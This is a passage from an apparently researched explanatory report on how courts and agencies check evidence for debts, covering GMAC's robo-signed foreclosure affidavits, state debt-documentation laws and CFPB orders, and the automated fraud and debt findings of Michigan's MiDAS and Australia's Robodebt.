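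Toor (2010), a Vermont judge, refused to decide *GMAC Mortgage, LLC v. McCarty* on affidavits alone. GMAC's lawyer had sent her a replacement affidavit, with a letter admitting that the first might not have been based on personal knowledge or signed in front of a notary. She wrote that she was "at a loss to understand" how she could rely on the replacement, given that GMAC had apparently filed a false affidavit before. She required the signer to testify in court, "not by telephone, but in person". She postponed the hearing so that the parties could first try mediation, for which she strongly urged the homeowner, Julia McCarty, to find a lawyer.

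Toor's order fits the problem better than a fine does, because a witness in a courtroom can be asked what she looked at. With a replacement affidavit, the judge has to trust the same company again, on the same kind of evidence. But the order is expensive to follow. Stephan's team was receiving about 400 requests a day, and GMAC would have had to hire a great many people to send a witness to court for each one. Most servicers could expect to repair their pending cases more cheaply by filing new affidavits from someone who had read the records.

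### Pauses, certifications and the 2012 settlement

On September 20, 2010, GMAC announced that it had found a problem with how it signed court forms. It suspended evictions and sales of foreclosed homes in 23 states where foreclosures usually go through the courts. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and PNC then halted foreclosure sales in the same states. At Chase, a supervisor had testified that she and seven other managers signed about 18,000 documents a month. The press called the practice "robo-signing". Bank of America extended its halt to all 50 states on October 8, and ten days later said it would resume in the original 23.

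Two states tried to have foreclosure papers checked earlier. In February 2010, before the scandal became national, Florida's Supreme Court required someone to swear to the facts in a residential foreclosure complaint, to the best of their knowledge and belief, when it was filed. In October 2010, New York's court administrators required the lender's lawyer to affirm, under penalty of perjury, that a representative of the lender had reviewed the records and confirmed to the lawyer that the court papers were accurate. Stephan had testified that lawyers normally contacted him only when a document was late, so the New York rule required a conversation that GMAC's system had largely eliminated.

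A lawyer's certification can also be false. *Mortgage mess redux*, a Reuters investigation (Paltrow, 2011), describes a Brooklyn foreclosure in which HSBC's lawyer affirmed that he had confirmed the facts with HSBC officials. Judge Arthur Schack found that these people worked for the servicer, Ocwen. He threw out the case and threatened HSBC's chief executive with sanctions. HSBC blamed Ocwen, and Ocwen denied that its lawyers had misled the court. The certification rule still helped, because the lawyer had stated specifically whom he had spoken to, and a sceptical judge could check that.

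In the spring of 2011, 14 servicers settled with federal bank regulators. They promised to stop filing false documents and maintained that they had already stopped by the end of 2010. Paltrow then searched county and court records in five states and found six known robo-signers still signing thousands of mortgage assignments (documents that transfer a mortgage to a new holder). One of them, Bryan Bly, had testified in 2010 that he signed up to 5,000 a day and did not understand key terms in them. His lawyer replied that signing large numbers of assignments is not improper. That is correct, since an assignment need not contain sworn claims about a borrower's account, but false notarisation, which Bly had also described, is harder to defend.

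In February 2012, 49 states and the federal government announced the largest settlement, worth about $25 billion, with the five biggest servicers, including Ally. Its standards required affidavits to be accurate, complete and supported by reliable evidence. Signers needed personal knowledge, which they could get by reviewing the servicer's own records. Servicers could not pay staff in ways that encouraged haste. In pending cases, they had to replace defective affidavits and tell the borrower. An independent monitor oversaw compliance.

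The definition of personal knowledge was realistic, since nobody at a large servicer personally sees a borrower's payments arrive. It resembles the truthful wording that the judge in Midland's case had recommended to debt buyers. Signers now had to do the reading that Stephan had skipped. The rule about pay would not have affected Stephan, who testified that his salary did not depend on how many documents he signed.

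### A paperwork fault or false evidence

The servicers maintained that the facts in the affidavits were correct, even though the procedure had been wrong. Their argument was strongest in cases like that of Gordon James, another Maine borrower whose foreclosure rested on one of Stephan's affidavits. James admitted missing multiple payments since 2007. GMAC conceded that the affidavit was defective, stopped relying on it and filed a new declaration from a different employee confirming the default. GMAC argued that a ruling in James's favour would be a windfall for a man who had not paid his mortgage.

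If a second witness checks the records properly and reaches the same figures, the first witness's carelessness has done the borrower little harm. Even Paltrow, a critic of the servicers, reported that the vast majority of homeowners in foreclosure were behind on their payments. The Congressional Research Service expected most of the affected borrowers to lose their homes eventually, and cited an estimate that each month of delay cost a servicer over $1,300 on a $200,000 loan.

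But GMAC's filing in the James case also corrected an error. Its lawyers had believed that the note lacked an endorsement transferring it to U.S. Bank, so Stephan had added one, and his affidavit relied on it. GMAC later found the correct original, which already had one. It called the error an inadvertent inaccuracy that changed nothing, which may be true. Still, GMAC had presented the wrong document to a court as the original note, and the error came to light in a case that the borrower was contesting.

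The court must also decide more than whether a borrower is in arrears. She may owe less than the servicer claims, which affects what she must pay to keep the house and, in some states, what she still owes after the sale. In the 2006 Florida case, GMAC's affidavit dated the default to a payment due on February 1, 2004. The homeowners' lawyer told Kwiatanowski that they had cancelled cheques showing that GMAC had cashed payments that January and February. She replied that this was a matter for the payment research department. The screen she used to prepare affidavits could not show that a borrower had disputed the account.

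Some borrowers said they had not been in arrears. Michael and Pamella Negrea of Eastlake, Ohio, faced foreclosure suits in 2001, 2005 and 2009, although they had never missed a payment, according to a Cleveland newspaper article that Cox gave to Congress. A 2003 settlement had cancelled the penalties on their account, but GMAC applied their new payments to those penalties and then treated the couple as behind. The Negreas recovered more than $217,000, but GMAC sued them again within the year.

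Mistakes about ownership were probably easier to make because so many loans had changed hands. Almost seven weeks after his deposition in Bradbury's case, Stephan certified that GMAC owned a loan that Freddie Mac listed on its website as its own. In another Maine case, JPMorgan Chase claimed to have transferred a loan in 2009 to a trust that had stopped accepting loans in 2005. Cox discovered that the bank had already admitted in a New York bankruptcy case that a matching transfer was fictitious. The bank withdrew its motion when he confronted it. Ownership matters to a borrower because it determines who can agree to change the loan, and paying the wrong party may not discharge the debt.

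*U.S. Bank v. Ibanez*, decided by Massachusetts's highest court in January 2011, shows why a missing transfer is a more serious defect than a bad signature. Massachusetts lenders can foreclose without going to court, so the case did not depend on a robo-signed affidavit. U.S. Bank, as trustee for a securities trust, sold Antonio Ibanez's house at a 2007 auction in which it was also the buyer. It later asked a court to confirm its title but could not prove that it had held the mortgage at the time of the sale. The assignment it produced was made more than a year after the sale. The court held that the sale was void and that a later assignment could not make it valid unless that assignment confirmed a valid earlier one.

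A servicer can fix a bad signature by having a competent witness read the records and sign again. That would not have fixed the defect in *Ibanez*, because the bank could not show that it had any right to sell the house on the day it did so. To foreclose properly, it would have had to establish its ownership of the mortgage and start over. Yet Ibanez had defaulted, and Paltrow quotes a concurring justice who saw "no apparent actual unfairness" to the homeowners. The justice agreed with the result because foreclosure is such a powerful act that a lender must follow the law strictly.

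It is hard to say how often robo-signing concealed errors of either kind. Paltrow looked at 50 foreclosure cases in Duval County, Florida, on loans from New Century, a lender that collapsed in 2007. He found no endorsements on any of the notes in the court files. Some endorsements may have been on originals that nobody copied in full, an explanation Wells Fargo suggested for similar gaps in its own cases. Cox told Congress that he had no statistics on improper foreclosures, only his own experience and a steady flow of reports from other lawyers. An Ally executive testified that the company's review had found no foreclosure on a borrower who was not in default, but Ally was reviewing its own files, and default was the easiest fact to confirm.

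The regulators' 2011 settlements provided for a better test, in which outside consultants hired by the servicers would examine individual foreclosures for financial harm. In January 2013 the regulators stopped most of these reviews before the consultants had finished. The servicers instead paid borrowers by broad category, usually without anyone deciding whether the foreclosure had been wrong.

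## Laws that require debt plaintiffs to show documents, 2011 to 2026

The Michigan clerks who asked debt buyers for supporting documents lost in court because no rule entitled them to ask. Several other states have written such rules. One of the earliest, California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, began as a stricter bill. The first versions, such as the California Legislature's *SB 890* (2011), would have required a debt buyer to attach the original contract to its complaint. If the debt had changed hands more than once, the buyer would also have needed admissible written evidence of "an unbroken chain of ownership interests".

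The industry objected that even original lenders could not always produce so much documentation. Two years of negotiation weakened the requirements (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, *More Paper in California*, 2024). The Act that passed in 2013 binds debt buyers, but not original lenders, and applies to debts sold on or after January 1, 2014.

### What California requires at each stage

Before contacting the woman with the old credit card in the example, the debt buyer must have a document showing that she agreed to the debt. For a card, the latest monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer is enough. The buyer must also have certain information about the debt's history, but it does not need the documents behind that information. The woman sees none of this unless she asks in writing. The buyer then has 15 days to send her the material, and if it cannot, it must stop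 collecting until it does.

If the buyer sues, section 1788.58 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reprints, requires nine allegations in the complaint:

1. The plaintiff is a debt buyer.
2. The debt arose from a particular kind of transaction, which the complaint briefly describes.
3. The plaintiff is the sole owner of the debt, or has authority to act for all the owners.
4. The balance at charge-off was a stated sum, with separate totals for any interest and fees added since and an explanation of them.
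5. The default, or the last payment, happened on a stated date.
6. A named lender, with an address and an account number, charged the debt off.
7. That lender's records gave a particular name and last known address for the debtor.
8. The debt then passed to the purchasers listed, each with an address.
9. The plaintiff has complied with the rules that apply before contact.

The buyer must also attach the contract or card statement. Most of the required items correspond to a known weakness in debt buyers' data. The complaint against the woman would have to list the bank's $2,600 and the buyer's $400 separately, and it would name the bank, so she could tell which card the unfamiliar company was suing over. But a buyer can copy nearly all of the required items from its spreadsheet row, along with any errors.

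A debt buyer must submit business records only when the defendant has not responded and the buyer wants a default judgment. Section 1788.60 requires records that support the allegations and a sworn declaration that they are authentic. The request must go to a judge, not a clerk. If papers are missing, the judge can refuse the default judgment and can dismiss the case.

Courts did not apply the Act consistently. By 2016 California's attorney general believed they were entering "a large number of default judgments" for plaintiffs who had not complied. In 2018 the Judicial Council, which writes the state's court forms, introduced a special request form that lists the Act's requirements above the signature of the plaintiff or its lawyer. Many people urged the council to require signing under penalty of perjury, but it declined, reasoning that the Act did not authorise this.

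### New York, Washington and Virginia

New York requires evidence from a debt's earlier owners. Its courts adopted rules in 2014 for credit card cases in which a plaintiff asks a clerk for a default judgment. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Overview of Consumer Credit Reform*, the Consumer Credit Fairness Act of 2021 extended essentially the same rules to all consumer debt from May 2022. To win by default, a debt buyer now needs a sworn statement from the original creditor about the debt, the missed payments, the sale of the account and the amount due at that time. Each later seller must swear to its own sale, and the buyer's witness must set out the whole chain of title.

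This addresses a problem that honest wording in Midland's affidavits would not have fixed, which is that the debt buyer's employees cannot look at the account itself. A bank employee can, but may not do so.

New York has also added a check on service that doesn't depend on anyone reading the evidence. The plaintiff gives the clerk a stamped envelope containing a notice of the lawsuit, addressed to the place where the process server claims to have delivered the papers. The clerk mails it, and the court must wait at least 20 days before entering a default judgment. If the envelope comes back as undeliverable, the court cannot enter a default judgment unless the address matches the one the state's motor vehicle department has for the defendant. Because the clerk mails the notice, a process server who invents a visit, as the plaintiffs in *Sykes* alleged happened, cannot control whether the envelope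 comes back.

Washington and Virginia passed versions of the same model law in 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, wrote the model with advice from consumer groups, the collections industry and court leaders, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Applauds New Virginia Laws Improving Debt Collection Process* (2026). The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act* (2026) covers suits that begin on or after January 1, 2027, and Virginia's version takes effect six months later. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia's New Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act* (2026) reports a similar bill in Pennsylvania.

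Both laws cover original creditors as well as debt buyers. They also require plaintiffs to produce the documents at the start of the case, because a court can enter a default judgment only if the complaint contained the required details. The complaint must come with a plain warning of what may happen if the defendant does nothing.

Washington and Virginia differ on proof of ownership. Washington requires every assignment from the original creditor onwards, a requirement similar to the one California dropped. Virginia's *Uniform Consumer Debt Default Judgments Act* requires a list of the owners, with dates, and documents "sufficient to demonstrate" the plaintiff's authority to collect. A debt buyer in Washington must also disclose whether anyone sold the debt without a warranty of accuracy, so a judge can see whether a seller declined to vouch for the figures.

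Unlike the Michigan clerks, Washington courts will be able to refuse a default, or warn the plaintiff on their own initiative that they will dismiss the case unless it files a proper complaint within 30 days. Under the two laws, a court must check that the complaint includes the required statements and attachments, but neither law expressly requires a judge to compare the attached card statement with the sum claimed. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* overstates this requirement when it says that the laws compel courts to confirm that the documents are accurate. Neither law applies when a government sues for money owed to it.

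### The federal orders of 2015

In September 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending and debt collection, acted against the two largest debt buyers, Encore and Portfolio Recovery Associates. It found that they had sent tens of thousands of debts to law firms with only a handful of lawyers, and in many cases had not tried to obtain the documents supporting them. They relied on consumers not defending themselves. Both had used affidavits whose signers falsely claimed they had reviewed original account documents.

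According to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray*, the CFPB ordered Encore to refund up to $42 million, stop collecting $125 million in debts and pay a $10 million penalty. Portfolio Recovery Associates had to pay $19 million in consumer relief and an $8 million penalty. The CFPB's *Portfolio Recovery Associates* also lists what the company could no longer do, including suing without intending to prove the debt and stating an amount it could not substantiate.

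These orders might have worked where individual lawsuits had not, because a regulator can demand a company's files without waiting for a defendant to object. But both companies were soon in trouble again. In September 2020 the CFPB sued Encore for violating its order, alleging among other things that Encore had sued people without having the required documents. The RegReport's *CFPB proposes $15 million penalty, plus redress, against Encore Capital Group* (2020) describes a settlement that extended terms of the 2015 order for five more years. That extension would have ended around October 2025.

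The order against Portfolio Recovery Associates also ran for five years. In March 2023 the CFPB charged the company with violating many of the order's requirements while it was in force, and a federal court entered a new order by agreement in April 2023. The 2015 orders have therefore probably lapsed, but the 2023 order still bound Portfolio Recovery Associates in April 2026, when the CFPB was opposing the company's attempt to get out of it, according to Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Portfolio Recovery Associates, LLC*.

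### What changed in California's courts

Aneja and colleagues at the Debt Collection Lab, a research group, examined 1,631,054 debt cases filed between 2011 and 2020 in 16 California counties that hold over 80% of the state's population. They compared debt buyers' cases before and after 2014, using original creditors, to whom the Act did not apply, as a comparison group to account for changes in the economy or court staffing that could also affect the results.

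They measured how the gap between the two groups changed. In an invented example, debt buyers' default judgment rate falls from 50% to 46% while original creditors' rises from 48% to 51%. The debt buyers' rate has fallen by only 4 points, but by 7 points relative to the original creditors' rate. This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the Act. Their default judgment rates did move in parallel in the years before it took effect, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it held afterwards.

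Aneja and colleagues found that debt buyers' default judgment rate fell by about 7 percentage points relative to that of original creditors. On average, 49% of all cases filed ended in default judgment. The fall began about a year after the Act took effect and lasted about three and a half years. Time to judgment in debt buyers' cases also rose by 10 weeks relative to original creditors' cases. The average time to judgment was 42 weeks. After 2019 the gap in default rates was back to its level before the Act, and by 2020 the gap in time to judgment was too.

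Only 8% of defendants answered, and the Act made no significant difference to that rate. It also left in place a large obstacle, the fee of at least $225 that a California defendant must pay to answer unless a judge waives it. In Connecticut, which charges no fee, the response rate was 16% over a similar period, though the two states may differ in other ways.

Defendants were not answering more often, so the drop in defaults probably came from judges refusing default judgments and plaintiffs settling first or not requesting them. Better delivery of court papers can't explain the drop, because the share of debt buyers' cases with reported delivery rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the original creditors' share, which should have made defaults easier to get.

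The timing of the effect is hard to explain. The Act covers only debts sold from 2014 onwards, so in the early years many suits concerned older debts that it did not cover. The effect should have grown as those debts ran out, but it disappeared when the Act should have covered nearly all new suits. Debt buyers may have learned to obtain the documents, so that the default rate rose again because their cases were better documented. Or judges may have stopped checking. The default rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for defendants.

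The data have other limits. The researchers classified frequent plaintiffs as original creditors or third-party collectors, and some of those collectors may not have been debt buyers under the Act. More than 13% of the cases were still pending when the data ended, so the results for the last years are less certain. Aneja and colleagues concluded that debt collection in California's courts had been "business as usual" over time.

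### How often the papers were missing

In 2020 the Center for Responsible Lending, an American research and advocacy group, checked whether plaintiffs had complied by examining the files for a random sample of 400 cases filed between 2012 and 2017 in California's ten most populous counties. It reported that 61% of the cases lacked the minimum documentary evidence the Act requires.

Fewer than one in three cases filed in the period fell under the Act, because most concerned debts sold before 2014, so that figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. Among the cases the Act did cover, almost 25% of default judgments went to plaintiffs who had not filed the required papers. That percentage rests on few cases. If the sample had the same proportion of covered cases as the wider filings, it contained at most about 130 covered cases, and about two-thirds of those resolved ended in default. The 25% would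 then represent roughly 20 judgments.

Even so, 20 such judgments are hard to excuse when the law requires a judge to look for the documents. The Center for Responsible Lending also found that documents were missing more often in cases that clerks had processed, and that only 4% of dismissals were for insufficient documentation. The default rate among resolved cases was 66.3% under the Act and 63.7% outside it. This difference doesn't contradict the relative fall that Aneja and colleagues found, because it compares different debts and doesn't account for what was happening to original creditors.

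Filings by the largest debt buyers in these counties fell from almost 120,000 in 2012 to around 32,000 in 2015, but this change, too, may not be due to the Act. Filings were falling nationally, and Aneja and colleagues found no significant change in the number of suits per plaintiff when they compared debt buyers with original creditors. The Act also did not produce the rush to court that Narita, the industry's defender, had warned of in 2013.

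Connecticut and Minnesota have similar requirements. The Pew Charitable Trusts summarise research from those two states and California, and report that courts "may not be thoroughly evaluating" what plaintiffs submit and may therefore be granting judgments in meritless cases.

### Whether document rules make credit dearer

Debt buyers argue that such rules hurt borrowers as a whole, because lenders that recover less from unpaid accounts, or get less for selling them, may lend less or charge more. Several economic studies support part of this argument. They found that stricter debt collection laws lead to less consumer credit, and one found that some borrowers turned to expensive payday loans instead. But these studies combine different kinds of regulation, such as licensing, bans on certain practices, fines and document rules.

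The Debt Collection Lab tested document rules separately in *Debt Documentation Requirements in State Courts and Access to Credit* (Aneja, Faundez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared states with and without the rules, before and after the change. They found no evidence of a decline in the number of open credit cards, access to cards or total card debt.

The findings are preliminary, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that none exists. The outcomes also measure how much credit people had, not the interest they paid, so the claim that credit becomes more expensive remains largely untested. And if California is typical, debt buyers kept filing as many suits and eventually won default judgments as often as before, so lenders had little reason to change their terms. Rules that courts enforced strictly might cost lenders more, but they would presumably also stop more bad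 claims.

### Documents that nobody reads

Requiring documents might deter debt buyers from filing weak or small claims, even if no one reads the documents, because finding them takes effort. In California, however, the number of suits and the sums at stake did not change significantly. Defendants might also enforce the rule, since they can sue a debt buyer for breaking it, but they have to know that a document is missing, and most never respond to the lawsuit. Enforcement is then left to the courts, and some California default judgments were entered with documents missing, which suggests that courts did not always check.

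The rule still has some value for a defendant who learns of the judgment later. California has extended the deadline for reopening a default judgment over improper service from two years to six. A defendant who finds out when her wages are garnished can look in the court file for the bank's name, the balance and the last payment. Without the rule, the file might contain only the debt buyer's own figures.

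For everyone else, the benefit depends on having enough people to read the files. A card statement protects a defendant only if someone at the court reads it, though some requirements need less reading, and New York's returned envelope needs almost none. The number of files is also growing. The Pew Charitable Trusts cite an analysis showing that one company, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in four states in 2025 as in 2019. Los Angeles is trying AI-assisted review of debt claims.

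## Automated government claims in Michigan and Australia, 2013 to 2025

Most of these document rules matter only when a creditor goes to court, and a government often doesn't need to. A benefits agency can decide on its own that a person owes it money, then take the money from her wages or tax refund. A private creditor must file a case before it can win by default, but a person who disputes an agency's claim has to start the case herself, usually by appealing before a short deadline.

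Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department both automated this process in the 2010s. They made much the same mistake with people's wages, and both later had to refund large sums.

### How Michigan automated findings of fraud

In 2011 Michigan shortened its unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for software to detect fraud, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The state's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013.

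MiDAS looked for conflicts between the benefits a person claimed and the wages her employers reported. Employers reported wages quarterly, but eligibility for benefits depended on weekly earnings. MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. In her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling reprinted by FindLaw, Judge Batchelder gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 a week since the start of January, so her benefits would look improper.

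After finding such a conflict, or after a former employer objected to the claim, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through her online account. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and then why she believed she was entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, none of them for a person who simply thought she had qualified. Only her answer to that question affected the result. Choosing "I needed the money", or saying that somebody else had filed or certified the claim for her, led to a finding of fraud, even if she had answered "no" to the first question. Four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a finding of innocent overpayment. Only "Other" took the case out of the automated process.

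The agency also made fraud findings against claimants who did not reply. In an earlier ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they missed the deadline, the agency treated them as having knowingly and intentionally misled it. The federal Labor Department found that most of the automated fraud findings arose this way.

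The person then owed the benefits, a penalty of two to four times that amount, and interest at 1% a month. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, to repay $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. A former director of the agency said that no other state had a penalty as high as four times the benefits, and that most charged 10% to 15%. If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS began collecting automatically, starting with tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

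A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended a more cautious approach. It suggested spreading wages evenly only when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about her earnings, and having an examiner review each decision the software recommended. CSG also warned that claimants might think the questionnaire was voluntary. But the agency's new form left out the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

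### What the agency found when it checked

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of 22,427 of the more than 50,000 cases the system had flagged. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figure, and the wide coverage prompted a congressman to call for a full review. Batchelder notes that people have since questioned the figure.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of all 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The agency had used software alone to decide 40,195 of them, and it reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the software had referred the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings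 of fraud, or 70%. It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In most of the reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, they had not earned the reported wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. So the data match may have been reasonably good at finding overpayments, even though the fraud findings were mostly wrong. Because the penalty for fraud was four times the benefits, the agency demanded $5,000 plus interest from a person who had received $1,000 by mistake and owed only that amount.

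### How averaging created debts in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a similar method to recover welfare payments, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's income from tax office records, divided it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Benefits depended on actual fortnightly income, which annual tax data cannot show.

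Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she is out of work and on benefit. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight for which she claimed.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. At an income of A$1,000, she would lose A$400 and be entitled to only A$100. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,200, although she received what the law allowed. The calculation would have been right if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and reported nothing. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but many people claim benefits because their work has stopped.

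In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and contained a false statement that the method of calculating payments would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

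According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### Why this was not a software bug

MiDAS had at least one ordinary software fault. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records that the Detroit Free Press obtained showed a major problem in importing data, so the agency often accused people without all the information it needed. An engineer could find such a fault by comparing what the system did with what its designers intended.

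The same test would not have caught the averaging, because the designers intended it. Both systems divided correctly, but a total for a quarter or a year does not show what someone earned in a particular week or fortnight. Michigan also wrongly inferred that people who did not reply had meant to deceive. Dropping the legal presumption that computers work properly, which English courts have applied, would not have helped either, because the computers were working properly in this respect.

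A wrong inference is in some ways easier to contest than a bug. If the woman in the Australian example knows how the department reached its figure, she needs only her payslips to contest it, not the source code. Sometimes the record itself looks suspicious. The notice Michigan sent to Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to the end of June 2014. Few people have pay that regular, and a reader who knew about the averaging would have recognised the pattern at once. But Cole testified that she never received the notice.

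### Treating silence as an admission

Many people who did not reply had probably never seen the agency's letters. MiDAS searched records going back six years and used whatever address was on file. Kristen Mendyk, a third plaintiff, had moved, and the post office returned several letters as undeliverable while the agency was taking her wages and tax refunds. Claimants also got a generic email telling them to check an online account that many no longer used. The state's auditor found that over 90% of calls to the phone number on the fraud notices went unanswered.

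In Australia, Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. The government had sent its letters to an old address. It claimed it had overpaid her A$2,754 in student support in 2012 (Carney, 2019).

The agencies had an argument for requiring a reply, since claimants have a duty to report their earnings and are more likely than the agency to have the payslips. Some of the Michigan plaintiffs were also careless. Cahoo admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails. Mendyk conceded that she had misreported her wages, though she maintained that this was a mistake, and that she was responsible for keeping her address current.

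But this only justifies asking claimants questions. In a civil court, a defendant who does not respond admits the specific allegations in the complaint, whereas Michigan's questionnaire mentioned only a "question of eligibility". In 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. It is hard to see how claimants could, by not responding, admit to an accusation they had not been told about.

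Australia's inference from silence was less extreme than Michigan's because it produced a debt rather than a finding of fraud, but it still reversed the burden of proof. People had to explain the gap between the two income figures, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and if they could not, the department treated its average as correct. The tax data justified asking people about their earnings, but a failure to answer gave the department no new information about what they had earned in any particular fortnight.

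### What human involvement added

The companies that built and managed MiDAS argued that automated decisions were a "myth", because examiners had worked on most of the plaintiffs' cases. The case files show that an employee could work on a case without deciding it. An employee had opened each of Mendyk's cases, but the decisions were marked "batch", which indicated an automatic step. The system had made these decisions within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

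Even when examiners made the decision, they applied the same rules as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a finding of fraud. This may be why the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had taken part. That was about half the rate for the software alone, but the comparison is rough because the cases that went to investigators may have been different to begin with.

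Stephen Geskey, the former director, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud, but that the agency had not followed his advice. The agency stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015. The following month, a federal official warned that an automated system "may not" make such determinations and that people must first have a chance to rebut the allegations. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban is useful, but an examiner who applied the old rules by hand would repeat many of the same mistakes.

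### Getting to a judge in Michigan

Claimants could appeal to an administrative law judge, then to a commission, and then to a court. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7%. According to Batchelder, claimants who got a hearing arrived without knowing what they had to disprove, because nobody there could consult MiDAS and the agency had no paper copies.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 while his protest was unresolved. In September, the agency finally read what he had submitted, agreed that he had been eligible for benefits, and returned the money.

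Bauserman sued for damages. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people can claim money from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied to the claim that the agency had taken property without notice or a hearing. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept the test that lower courts had been using, and would have refused damages under it. The court did not decide whether Bauserman's allegations were true, and the case ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a judge approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment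 Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is a small fraction of the people affected, perhaps partly because of a six-month limit on such claims, which had already ruled out one of the three original plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, the federal case, were less successful. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let the case proceed, holding that any reasonable official would have known that taking people's property as the plaintiffs alleged was unlawful. But the defendants included individual supervisors, who are immune unless they violated a "clearly established" right. By 2023 the trial judge had refused to allow a class action, and the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits while she was still receiving them. The agency had sent notices with a right of appeal and had taken money months or years later.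 The Sixth Circuit ruled two to one that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate, so the last two supervisors were immune.

The majority wrote that letting a computer program like MiDAS make findings about a person's intent "does not make sense", and that averaging did not make sense either. But it left open whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the constitution, so the ruling gives the next group of claimants little to rely on. Batchelder would have sent the case to a jury. In her view, the plaintiffs' loss occurred when the agency found them guilty and imposed the penalty, before they had any real chance to respond.

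### Australia's unpublished defeats

Australians who appealed had more success, at least in their own cases. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Terry Carney, the University of Sydney academic who wrote about Amato's case, made some of these rulings as a tribunal member in 2017.

The Department of Human Services neither appealed against these decisions nor changed its practice. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Without one, hundreds of thousands of other people did not learn that the tribunal had rejected the method behind their debts. GMAC had similarly, on a smaller scale,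 treated a Florida judge's order about false affidavits as applying only to Florida.

The rulings did not necessarily reach the officials responsible. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the branch that handled appeals told the commission she had not read a key decision. She said 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal issued each year. Her point about volume is fair, but somebody could have looked for the decisions on averaging. She also had not read the 2014 legal advice.

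A court ruling could have settled the question for everyone, but when Madeleine Masterton brought the first test case, the government promptly cancelled her debt, according to Independent Australia's *The rise and fall of Robodebt*. Amato then sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded shortly before trial, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand for her debt was not valid. The government abandoned the scheme that month. In May 2020 it announced repayments of about A$721 million to some 373,000 people (Carney, 2020).

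### The class settlements and the royal commission

Refunds did not compensate people for the time they went without the money or for the harm the demands caused them. A class action on behalf of about 648,000 people began in November 2019, and the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the sum covered interest for some group members and legal costs.

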